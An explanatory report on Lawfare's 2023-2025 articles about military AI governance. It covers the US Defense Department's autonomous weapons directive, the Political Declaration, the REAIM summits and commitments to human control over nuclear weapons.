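# Lawfare on military AI governance, 2023–2025: the US Political Declaration, the REAIM summits and autonomous weapons

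## What Lawfare covered, and the US weapons directive of January 2023

Lawfare is a US online publication on law and national security. Between 2023 and 2025 it published several articles on how governments should control the military use of artificial intelligence. The contributors wrote for themselves and did not always agree. The articles on US weapons policy were by John A. Emmons, an undergraduate at St. Olaf College and an intern at Lawfare, and Lauren Kahn, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Those on international governance were by Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia; Michael Depp; and Sarah Shoker with three co-authors.

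The oldest of the documents and talks Lawfare covered is Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which it issued in 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. The Political Declaration is a non-binding text on military AI that the United States published in February 2023 and revised that November. Other states may endorse it. REAIM is a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The UN term still has no agreed definition.

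International humanitarian law, which US documents call the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict and applies regardless of what happens to these efforts. It requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, whether or not their weapons are autonomous. The debate in Lawfare was about what states should add to this law. Of these efforts, only the US directive gives named officials the power to reject a particular weapon.

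### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone activates it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition also covers weapons that an operator monitors and can stop, which the department calls operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Paul Scharre's line-by-line commentary, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), calls this the most significant clarification in the revision because it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is. Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, led the group that drafted the 2012 original.

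Designers must build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate".

The directive does not require a human to approve each strike. Commanders and operators can exercise their judgment beforehand, when they choose the weapon, place and time, and let the machine select the individual target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in department policy, and the 2023 text does not use it either. The misreading has persisted. In June 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official was still describing the directive as keeping a human operator in the loop.

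After launch, the weapon must finish an engagement within a timeframe and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask an operator for more input. The department also requires realistic tests of hardware and software against an adversary who adapts, including a search for unanticipated behavior. If the weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that its algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly. The glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so the directive does not promise zero errors.

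On top of the ordinary process for buying weapons comes the senior review. Before formal development, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the weapon needs a second round of approvals, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

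- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment ("materiel"), not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

Cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed platforms fall outside the directive altogether.

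The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and any one of the four reviewing officials can request a waiver. The waiver applies only to the review, not to the rules on testing and human judgment, which are in other parts of the directive.

### Two weapons in the review

A warship's missile defence system can be exempt from senior review. One example is the Navy's Aegis system, which Scharre describes as a weapon with several levels of autonomy. In automatic mode, Aegis selects incoming missiles and fires at them while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. That makes it an autonomous weapon system, but it qualifies for the exemption because an operator supervises it, the targets are missiles and not people, the ship has a crew aboard, and the attack comes too fast or in too great a number for anyone to handle shot by shot. The system must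 still go through testing and legal review, and the Navy must document why the exemption applies before formal development and again before fielding. The exemption covers only that use, so a commander who wanted to use the automatic mode against people would need senior approval first.

A munition that circles over an area, looks for a certain model of tank and dives on the first one it finds is autonomous. The operator has chosen the area and the model but no particular tank, and a model is not a specific target group. No exemption applies, because the munition is lethal and is not meant to defend a ship, a base or an uncrewed vehicle.

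The service that wants the munition sends a request to the under secretary for policy. Before formal development, the three officials check seven points, including whether the design leaves commanders room for appropriate judgment, whether the munition stays within its limits on time and area, whether the plan for using it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review. The project continues only if the officials approve it. The service then develops and tests the munition and returns for the second review. By then, the tests must have assessed its reliability under realistic conditions, training must be in place, and the lawyers must have finished their review. After that, a soldier can launch the munition, and it can destroy a tank that no person singled out. If the service later wants it to attack artillery as well,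 that would probably count as a substantially different target set, and the munition would have to go through both reviews again.

If the operator instead picks out one formation of tanks and the munition homes in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt. The classification depends more on intended use than on what the hardware can do. As a result, Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that could operate with full autonomy are in service as semi-autonomous ones by policy alone.

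### What changed from 2012

Lawfare first reported on the new directive two days after it took effect, in *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive* (Emmons, 2023). Emmons wrote that review "now falls under the purview" of a new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, and that the criteria for approval had not changed. The first claim is wrong if "review" means the decision, which senior officials make. The working group supports those officials and advises the services on whether a weapon needs their approval, but Scharre notes that it is "not a decision-making body". The second claim is too strong because, although the basic shape of the review stayed the same, the officials must now also consider geographic limits, risks to non-targets and the department's AI ethical principles.

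Kahn (2023) gave a fuller account in Lawfare that March, in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*. Kahn argued that the update clarified the policy without changing much of its substance, and that people had been misreading the policy in opposite directions for ten years. Outside the Pentagon, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch had called the 2012 version a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. Inside, some leaders saw the review as a bureaucratic barrier to building them. Kahn reads the directive as banning nothing and only identifying which weapons need extra scrutiny. That is right about the text, but Kahn's claim that the 2012 policy placed no restrictions on development or use goes a little too far, because a weapon that needs approval and cannot get it is restricted.

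These are the main changes, most of them from Scharre's comparison:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an autonomous weapon | No further intervention by a "human operator" | No further intervention by an "operator" |
| What testing must do | "Ensure" that systems work as they should | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they will |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
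| Defence of crewed bases and platforms | Exempt if the weapon is in the same place as people | Exempt even if people supervise it over a network |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No explicit rule | New review if the change is substantial |
| Request for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one official |

Removing the word "human" changes the meaning very little, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system".

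The wider exemptions have more practical effect. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* examined networked defence. If the network fails and nobody is on site, the weapon may still fire. That could save lives if an enemy jams communications before a missile attack, but the system could also kill people by firing in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the outlet that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work" in the exemption for uncrewed vehicles. A supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon for self-defence would need no senior approval, and if it wandered near enemy tanks, which usually have people inside, it could fight them.

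### A clearer procedure, or a weak one

Human Rights Watch (2023), in a review written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. The two groups welcomed the geographic limits but objected that nobody had explained what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who determines it, that the waiver remained, and that "sufficient confidence" is a weaker standard than "ensure". They also regretted the deletion of several references to "control", a word that covers physical acts as well as mental judgment. A Pentagon official answered that the drafters removed the word for technical accuracy, and that it had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". Above all, Human Rights Watch wanted prohibitions, but the directive has none, and even a weapon that targets people can go ahead if the senior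 officials approve it.

Human Rights Watch feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" covered only force aimed at the wrong target and left out other harm to civilians. This objection is weaker than the group's others because the full definition still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

Scharre's commentary starts with a more practical problem. The old directive required a review without explaining how to get one, and nothing in the acquisition process made a program office check whether its weapon needed one. The new version adds an address for requests, a working group to consult, a flow chart and a paperwork requirement. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association agreed that the procedure was clearer, and told Breaking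 Defense that it was meant to give program managers a green light.

Human Rights Watch and Scharre largely agree on what the revision did, and both describe the new testing language as softer. They disagree on how to judge it. Human Rights Watch compares the directive with the treaty it would like to see, while Scharre mostly asks whether officials can make the process work. By Scharre's standard, the revision is an improvement, at least on paper.

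Outsiders can't easily judge whether the senior review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations: either no program had combined the features that trigger a review, or any program that had was granted a waiver. Officials have since stopped answering such questions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson declined that September to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department still largely unforthcoming. The public record does not show whether the review has ever stopped a weapon, and on this point Human Rights Watch's demand for transparency seems hard to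 rebut.

### The directive in 2026

The 2023 directive was due for replacement well before its ten-year term ended. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the department to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about a rapid rewrite and asked what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued for a broader update, with a definition that covers the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as well as the drone that carries out the strike. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan wrote. It is unconfirmed whether the department has issued it since, so the 2023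 directive may no longer be in force in December 2026.

Congress may write the review process into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The department can rewrite a directive in 90 days, but it could not do that to a statute. The draft also makes "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or terminate its operation, and take manual control. The system would have to record how it selected targets. A new repository would collect data on failures and near misses.

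The House committee's version would only tell the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind. The Arms Control Association reported that final passage of the Senate language was uncertain. The Senate's conditions would let an operator step in, but they do not require a person to approve each strike.

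## The case for the Political Declaration, and its critics

The State Department presented the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the REAIM summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023, three weeks after the Defense Department reissued Directive 3000.09. The declaration lists things that states "should" do when their armed forces develop or use AI, such as testing systems rigorously, training the people who use them, and having a way to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

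Steene and Jenks (2023), two Pentagon advisers, explain that the Political Declaration neither changes nor adds to states' obligations under international law. Steene helped develop the declaration.

### The argument for a broad, voluntary text

In the Lawfare article *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (2024), Kahn begins the case for the declaration by noting that very little international discussion or agreement covered most of what armed forces do with AI, including sorting intelligence, planning operations and running supply chains. UN diplomats had talked mainly about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and agreements on civilian AI, such as the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, left out military uses.

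Mistakes in these areas can be dangerous too. Kahn wrote that AI is often brittle, so a system can work flawlessly in tests and then fail in the field, and an adversary may mistake the failure for a deliberate act. The declaration has no exemptions, and Steene and Jenks say that its term "military AI capabilities" extends to software for payroll and promotions.

Michael Depp, then a research associate at the Center for a New American Security, had defended the declaration in Lawfare nine months before Kahn. In *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, Depp (2023) considered its broad wording a strength because many countries could easily agree to it. Treaty talks had stalled while the technology kept advancing, and he argued that shared norms could keep up better and, if widely accepted, could become the blueprint for a later treaty. One could add that governments that already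 test and audit their systems would give up less by signing a treaty that required it.

Kahn described the declaration as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step such as sharing information that makes a state's conduct more predictable to others. The great powers used such measures in the Cold War to lower the risk of an unintended nuclear war. Kahn gave four examples:

- President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955, which would have let each side photograph the other from the air, and which Moscow rejected at the time;
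- the hotline between Washington and Moscow;
- the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, on how the two navies should behave near each other;
- the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which called for advance notice of major troop manoeuvres.

Each measure dealt with one narrow way a government might misread another's actions, and Kahn argued that the measures worked because they reinforced one another. The declaration would likewise need other measures to reinforce it.

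The comparison is rather favourable to the declaration. The hotline and the naval agreement were between rivals, whereas neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration. The other side can also tell whether a government has kept its word to give notice of manoeuvres, because it knows whether the notice arrived. The declaration asks states only to "release appropriate information" about how they carry it out. Kahn saw part of the problem and called for some way to measure progress.

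Depp's second article, *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), makes a good argument against talking only to governments that already agree, which, Depp wrote, "is simply writing down an existing norm". To change behaviour, the United States would have to win over states that would not otherwise follow the declaration's practices.

### From twelve principles to ten

The United States published a revised text in November 2023, after negotiating with possible endorsers. It differs from the February version in more ways than Depp or Kahn described. *The law and the U.S.' new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023), by Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force major general and former deputy judge advocate general, reprinted the list that is the source of the February wording below.

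| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimize it | "Proactive steps" to minimize it |
| Methods, data and documentation | "Auditable" | "Transparent to and auditable by" defense personnel |
| Training | Users understand a system's capabilities and limits | The same, and training should reduce automation bias |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Phrase removed |
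| Deactivating a faulty system | A required design feature | One example of a safeguard |
| Protecting civilians | No call to use AI for this purpose | States should consider using AI to improve protection |
| Exports of military AI | A subject for further discussion | No mention |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over decisions to use them | No mention |

The drafters of the revision cut the twelve principles to ten by removing the nuclear principle and moving the one on continued discussions into a closing list of commitments. Kahn wrote that the revision "consolidates" the principles, but the drafters didn't merge any. Depp thought they had dropped the commitment to keep talking, but endorsing states still promise to "pursue continued discussions" and to promote the measures to the rest of the world.

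Apart from the nuclear clause, Depp saw the changes as improvements or as very minor. One improvement is the new warning about automation bias, which Steene and Jenks explain as trusting a machine too much and agreeing with its recommendations without thinking. Depp took the new word "proactive" to mean fixing bias before it shows, but the change probably means less than that. According to Steene and Jenks, the principle came from the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, which say "deliberate", while NATO's version says "proactive". The drafters may simply have moved towards language that allies had already accepted. They kept the qualifier "unintended" because some bias is wanted, such as when an army sets its promotion software to favour air defence specialists. The added transparency is also limited, since it gives no one outside a country's defence establishment a right to see anything.

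Some of the edits weakened the text. One removed "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of Directive 3000.09, and neither Depp nor Kahn mentioned the removal. The revised text still calls for training users well enough to make "context-informed judgments", but it no longer lists human judgment as part of the care that everyone involved should take.

### Endorsements, and the meeting of March 2024

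At the end of October 2023, a note published for the American Society of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), reported that no endorsing states had yet been announced. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris named 31, and by the middle of the month there were 45 besides the United States. Wang (2023), in the South China Morning Post, noted China's absence. Kahn counted 49 in January 2024. That March Depp wrote of more than 50, and the law firm Akin Gump put the number at 54 in *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

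The total doesn't seem to have grown much since. In November 2025, three researchers at the Center for a New American Security still put it at "more than 50" in their Breaking Defense article *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*.

According to Depp, more than half of the endorsers were European, but they also included Singapore, Malawi, Libya and the Dominican Republic. Depp wanted the United States to focus next on countries where its forces might need to operate autonomous systems, such as the Philippines, and on Norway, a NATO ally that had not yet endorsed the declaration.

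The endorsing states first met on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reported that 46 endorsing governments and 14 observers attended. They talked in private, without campaign groups, so that officials could discuss their own difficulties. The agenda drew heavily on Pentagon practice, including an online toolkit for checking AI projects against ethical principles.

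The governments divided the follow-up among three working groups. The United States and Bahrain took "assurance", which meant testing, well-defined uses and safeguards against failure. Canada and Portugal took "accountability", which included training and documentation. Austria led on "oversight", including legal reviews and the role of senior officials. The groups were to report to a second full meeting in 2025. US officials hoped for a conference every year, each hosted by a different endorser, and a senior Pentagon official said it was "really important" that "this is not just a piece of paper".

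After the change of administration in January 2025, US interest faded. That November the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, a year after supporting a similar one. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported the delegation's objection that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. Horowitz had promoted the declaration while at the Pentagon, but by February 2026 he and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, were describing its help for other militaries as work "previously done" and suggesting that the REAIM summits take it over.

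It is unconfirmed whether the second meeting took place or what the working groups produced. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement. Depp warned in 2023 that the declaration "could easily die on the vine" without significant American effort, and that forecast now seems fair.

### Too strict, or too weak

Dunlap thought the declaration was a useful starting point but worried that restrictions beyond what international law requires "could hobble the ability of commanders" fighting an enemy that had its own AI and ignored such limits. Dunlap cited two Army officers who argued that twenty years of counterinsurgency under tight rules of engagement had led soldiers and the public to expect more restraint than the law demands. New AI norms might have the same effect.

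Depp answered that the principles make for better weapons. A commander has no use for a weapon that behaves unpredictably, and designers have to address problems such as bias from the start, so it helps to announce the norms before the weapons exist. This argument is convincing for testing and clearly defined uses, but weaker where caution causes delays, since a review by senior officials can hold up a weapon that works well.

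A better reply is that the declaration is not binding, and that six of its ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", which leaves governments plenty of room to interpret them. The declaration also did not stop the United States from turning away from this kind of diplomacy in 2025.

Dunlap also objected that some of what the declaration calls best practice is already law, a point Depp did not answer. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict whom Dunlap quoted, gave the example of states' duty to review new weapons. Schmitt wanted a caveat that including a principle in a voluntary list does not make it optional. The November text says that military AI "must" comply with international law, but it has no such caveat and still says that states "should" conduct legal reviews. This objection seems sounder than the one about commanders.

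The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty, objected from the other side, with its members saying that the declaration "falls drastically short" of the framework most states in the UN talks had called for. One of its officials, quoted in the American Society of International Law's note, called the declaration an attempt to "radically undermine" work towards a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder.

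Depp replied that a declaration does not rule out a treaty. Austria's conduct supports this, since endorsing the declaration evidently did not weaken its interest in stricter rules. In 2018 it joined Brazil and Chile in proposing negotiations on a binding instrument, and it later led one of the declaration's working groups. In December 2025 it again sponsored the UN resolution on LAWS, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026).

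Depp also argued that treaty talks had failed because the United States, Russia and China stood in the way, and that norms would probably restrain bad behaviour better. The first argument is an awkward defence of the declaration, because the United States proposed it and was also one of the three countries blocking the talks. Depp gave no evidence for the second argument. The declaration does not prohibit any weapon, and nobody checks whether its endorsers keep their promises.

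### The missing nuclear clause

The February text asked states to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on "nuclear weapons employment". Depp's first article misquotes the last word as "deployment", but the second quotes it correctly. Employing a nuclear weapon means using it, while deploying one can mean just stationing it somewhere.

The word "informing" arguably extended the clause beyond the launch itself to the systems that detect incoming missiles and advise a president. Depp explained that the clause disappeared because many of the states that signed had no nuclear weapons and felt that agreeing to limits on such weapons would help to legitimize them.

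Both contributors wanted the nuclear powers to make the commitment separately. Kahn thought it "could be an easy win", because human control was already written US policy and the established practice of the United States, Britain and France. Depp was more cautious, and thought Russia would probably resist because it favoured nuclear systems that blur the line of human control. Depp thought the best venue was the regular meetings of the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States). If those talks failed, the three Western powers could ask other members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to support their own joint statement. Depp also wanted India, Pakistan and Israel to commit themselves.

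China agreed first, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 (Saltini and Pan 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). They jointly affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*. The affirmation came within a year of both articles and suggests that Kahn had reason for optimism, at least about a short statement between two governments. In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Depp called it a "valuable first step" and the overall progress "modest" (*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*).

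The Lima statement is narrower than the lost clause because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. In a July Lawfare podcast, Anderson, Keating and Patja's *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (2026), Vox correspondent Keating asked what a human in the loop is worth if that person gets "all their information from AI". A president might have 30 minutes or less to respond to an attack, so software that identifies threats and lists options is tempting. Keating recalled Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who held off reporting a warning of American missiles that turned out to be caused by light reflecting off clouds. Someone with a more advanced system might be less likely to question it. There is also little data to train such a system on, because there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

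A UN vote showed how hard it would be to go further. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in these systems. Russia said that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first.

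Depp was right to expect Russian resistance, though Russia's stated reason is close to an argument for the five-power talks that Depp proposed. Depp did not foresee opposition from the three governments whose policy already required human control. Their votes also count against Kahn's "easy win", if that win was meant to include detailed or wider commitments. The resolution covered whole command systems, not just the decision to launch, so the votes do not show that any of the three wants a machine to make that decision.

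Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control again in Shenzhen in November 2026, this time for military AI in general. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported the agreement from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account. Its scope is unclear. In a longer quotation in Faisal (2026), *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, Bessent said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version could allow a machine to act alone in a minor engagement. Either version would presumably cover the use of nuclear weapons.

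A week after Bessent spoke, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

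## Whether agreement can reach beyond US allies

Neither China nor Russia has endorsed the US Political Declaration. In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, a Lawfare paper published a month after the Declaration, Deeks (2023) argued that states would find it very difficult to agree globally on which national security uses of AI are acceptable unless a crisis intervened. Deeks, a former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, expected that until then they would mostly make their own rules, alone or in small groups of like-minded states.

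A year later, four other Lawfare contributors saw "something of a global consensus" forming on the use of AI for defence. The REAIM summits are a good test of the two views because the organizers invited many countries outside the US alliance system, including China.

### Why Deeks rejected the nuclear comparison

Deeks considers Cold War arms control a bad analogy for AI, though people who want new international rules often cite it. They argue that because the United States and the Soviet Union managed to limit their nuclear weapons, today's rivals should be able to limit AI that might be just as dangerous. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a Lawfare podcast on Deeks's book of the same name, covers the practical differences. Governments build nuclear weapons, which are hard to make, have few other uses and can be counted. AI is close to the opposite. Private companies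 develop much of it, and one model can summarize reports for an analyst or help an officer choose targets.

Deeks had given three more reasons in January 2023, in a short article for the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead* series. The threat from AI seemed less tangible than nuclear war and, for the time being, less existential. Unlike the two Cold War superpowers, the leading AI states saw themselves as being in different positions from one another. (A government that thinks it is ahead is presumably reluctant to accept equal limits.) And states kept their AI tools secret.

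The point about secrecy is the weakest of these, since nuclear programmes were secret too. How much an outsider can see matters more, because satellite photographs can show a missile silo but not a new version of targeting software. AI depends partly on physical hardware, so export controls on it can slow the spread of large language models, though not stop it. But counting a country's chips would not show what its armed forces were doing with them.

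Deeks thought that hostile cyber operations, such as attacks on another country's computer networks, were a better guide. Years of diplomacy on these had produced what Deeks called "pretty modest and pretty non-linear progress". The *Year Ahead* article drew five predictions about autonomous weapons from that record:

- a binding global agreement with new rules would be out of reach unless there was a major crisis;
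- states might reach basic agreement on how existing international law applies, though they would go on contesting it;
- close allies could set limits on certain uses, at least among themselves;
- the United States, Russia and China might agree not to use autonomous tools in very narrow areas, such as nuclear command and control;
- governments would do most of the work of setting expectations on their own, through policy statements and indictments.

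Deeks expected states to rely on espionage, covert action, sanctions and criminal prosecution against adversaries who misused AI. In the 2025 podcast, Deeks named NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as groups that could privately work out detailed rules on testing and senior approval. Allies could also restrain the United States. They sometimes see what the US government keeps from its own public, and if their lawyers object to a system, American officials may have to reconsider it or lose the allies' cooperation.

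Deeks said the underlying obstacle was "deep mistrust" among the countries that have these tools or want them. In *Ashley Deeks and Mark Klamberg on AI and National Security*, published by Lawfare in June 2024, Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues discussed efforts to regulate military AI and whether AI companies are legally responsible for military use of their systems. Klamberg is a professor of international law at Stockholm University.

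### A proposal to exchange test results

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, agreed that treaties and bans had become politically difficult, but were more hopeful about voluntary measures. Their article appeared on 18 March 2024, the day before the Political Declaration's endorsers first met. As signs of consensus, they cited the declaration, China's Global AI Initiative of October 2023, and the November meeting at which Presidents Biden and Xi reopened military talks and agreed to start a dialogue on AI. This evidence is rather weak, because they also describe the Chinese initiative as an alternative to the American text, and two governments can agree that military AI needs attention while wanting different rules for it.

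They proposed a data exchange for AI models. The precedent was the missile launch notices that Russia and the United States have exchanged since the Cold War, and which Russia kept sending during its invasion of Ukraine. States would share the results of red teaming and evaluations. In red teaming, people try to make a model cause harm, to find abilities, limits and biases that its developers missed. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safe it is, often with multiple-choice questions, puzzles or simulations.

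The declaration's endorsers could start by exchanging these findings, along with system cards, which list a model's known weaknesses. Governments could also hold joint red-teaming exercises, much like diplomatic war games, to observe how a model behaves. If they came to trust each other enough, they could share their testers' prompts and answer questionnaires about their data sets.

The authors thought that disclosing weaknesses would make accidental escalation less likely. Suppose a navy has told its neighbours that its recognition software sometimes mistakes fishing boats for patrol boats in fog. One of its drones later fires on a neighbour's fishing boat in fog, and the government says the system malfunctioned. The neighbour has some reason to believe this because the navy had already disclosed the flaw, and so has less reason to retaliate.

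This could work, but only for flaws that testers have found. A government could also use a disclosed flaw as cover for a deliberate attack, and an enemy could exploit it. The article partly answers the concern about exploitation by noting that test results are less likely than other information to reveal how a developer built a model, but an enemy could fool the drone without knowing that. Launch notices are easier to trust than test results because the other side can often detect the launch for itself. Joint exercises would make test results easier to trust, since each side would see them as they came in.

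Shoker and co-authors acknowledged other limits. The largest models have trillions of parameters, and no team has time to try enough prompts to reveal everything they can do. Evaluations were still at an early stage. Even allies are sometimes reluctant to share information about a military capability. Above all, states will join only if they see the risks in the same way, and the authors cited the difficulty of getting China into military-to-military talks as a warning. They hoped that shared test results would help create a common view. This is somewhat circular, because states would need some common view before they shared the results.

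Funding was also short. The authors contrasted the $10 million suggested for the US AI Safety Institute with the £100 million Britain had given its own institute. They did not expect either institute to set rules for how armed forces treat each other, though diplomats could use the institutes' testing methods.

Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team and Hickey was a researcher on it, while Reddie and Walker worked at the University of California, Berkeley. Lawfare printed these affiliations under the article. The affiliations matter because the authors wanted AI companies to help design measures that defence ministries once designed alone, and because the tests they describe suit the large language models that companies like OpenAI sell. The authors acknowledged that other kinds of AI should also concern policymakers.

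### The three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits to broaden a debate that had centred on autonomous weapons. Each summit ended with a non-binding document that governments could endorse.

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| What it mainly asks of states | Continue the dialogue and share good practice | Adopt national policies and keep humans responsible | Put the principles into practice at home and build confidence abroad |
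| Endorsements | 57, or "more than 60" | 61 | 35 at the close, later 45 |
| States attending | About 80 | 96, or "over 90" | 85 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Russia | No invitation | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague text had 25 points, according to Courthouse News, including a call to keep humans "responsible and accountable" for decisions made with military AI. It committed governments to little, and Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* describes it as "relatively unspecific" about concrete measures. That may be why both Washington and Beijing could accept it. But India, Brazil, South Africa and Austria attended without endorsing it.

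Sources disagree on the total. Just Security counted 57 states, but the Dutch foreign minister announced more than 60 countries (Hoekstra, 2023, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*). The official list, *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), suggests that some people may have counted territories and others only states. The minister may also have rounded up.

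Before the Seoul summit, 35 countries, including China, negotiated the text, according to Just Security's *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context*. China then declined to endorse the result. The REAIM (2024) outcome document was more demanding than its predecessor. Endorsers accepted that responsibility can never pass to a machine, that people should be able to understand and trace what a system produces, and that the use of force requires "appropriate" human involvement. They also encouraged legal reviews and confidence-building measures.

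In one clause, the drafters restored, almost word for word, the nuclear commitment that the United States had dropped from the Political Declaration ten months earlier. They added that this was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which would have helped to reassure the states that had objected before. With this wording, a much larger group than the nuclear powers accepted the clause.

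GZERO Media (2024) treated the nuclear clause as central to the agreement and stressed that China had not signed. But the clause was only part of one of the agreement's twenty paragraphs, and China joined the Lima statement two months later. China's decision not to sign in Seoul is therefore poor evidence that it rejected the principle. It may have objected to the clause's wider wording or to something else in the document.

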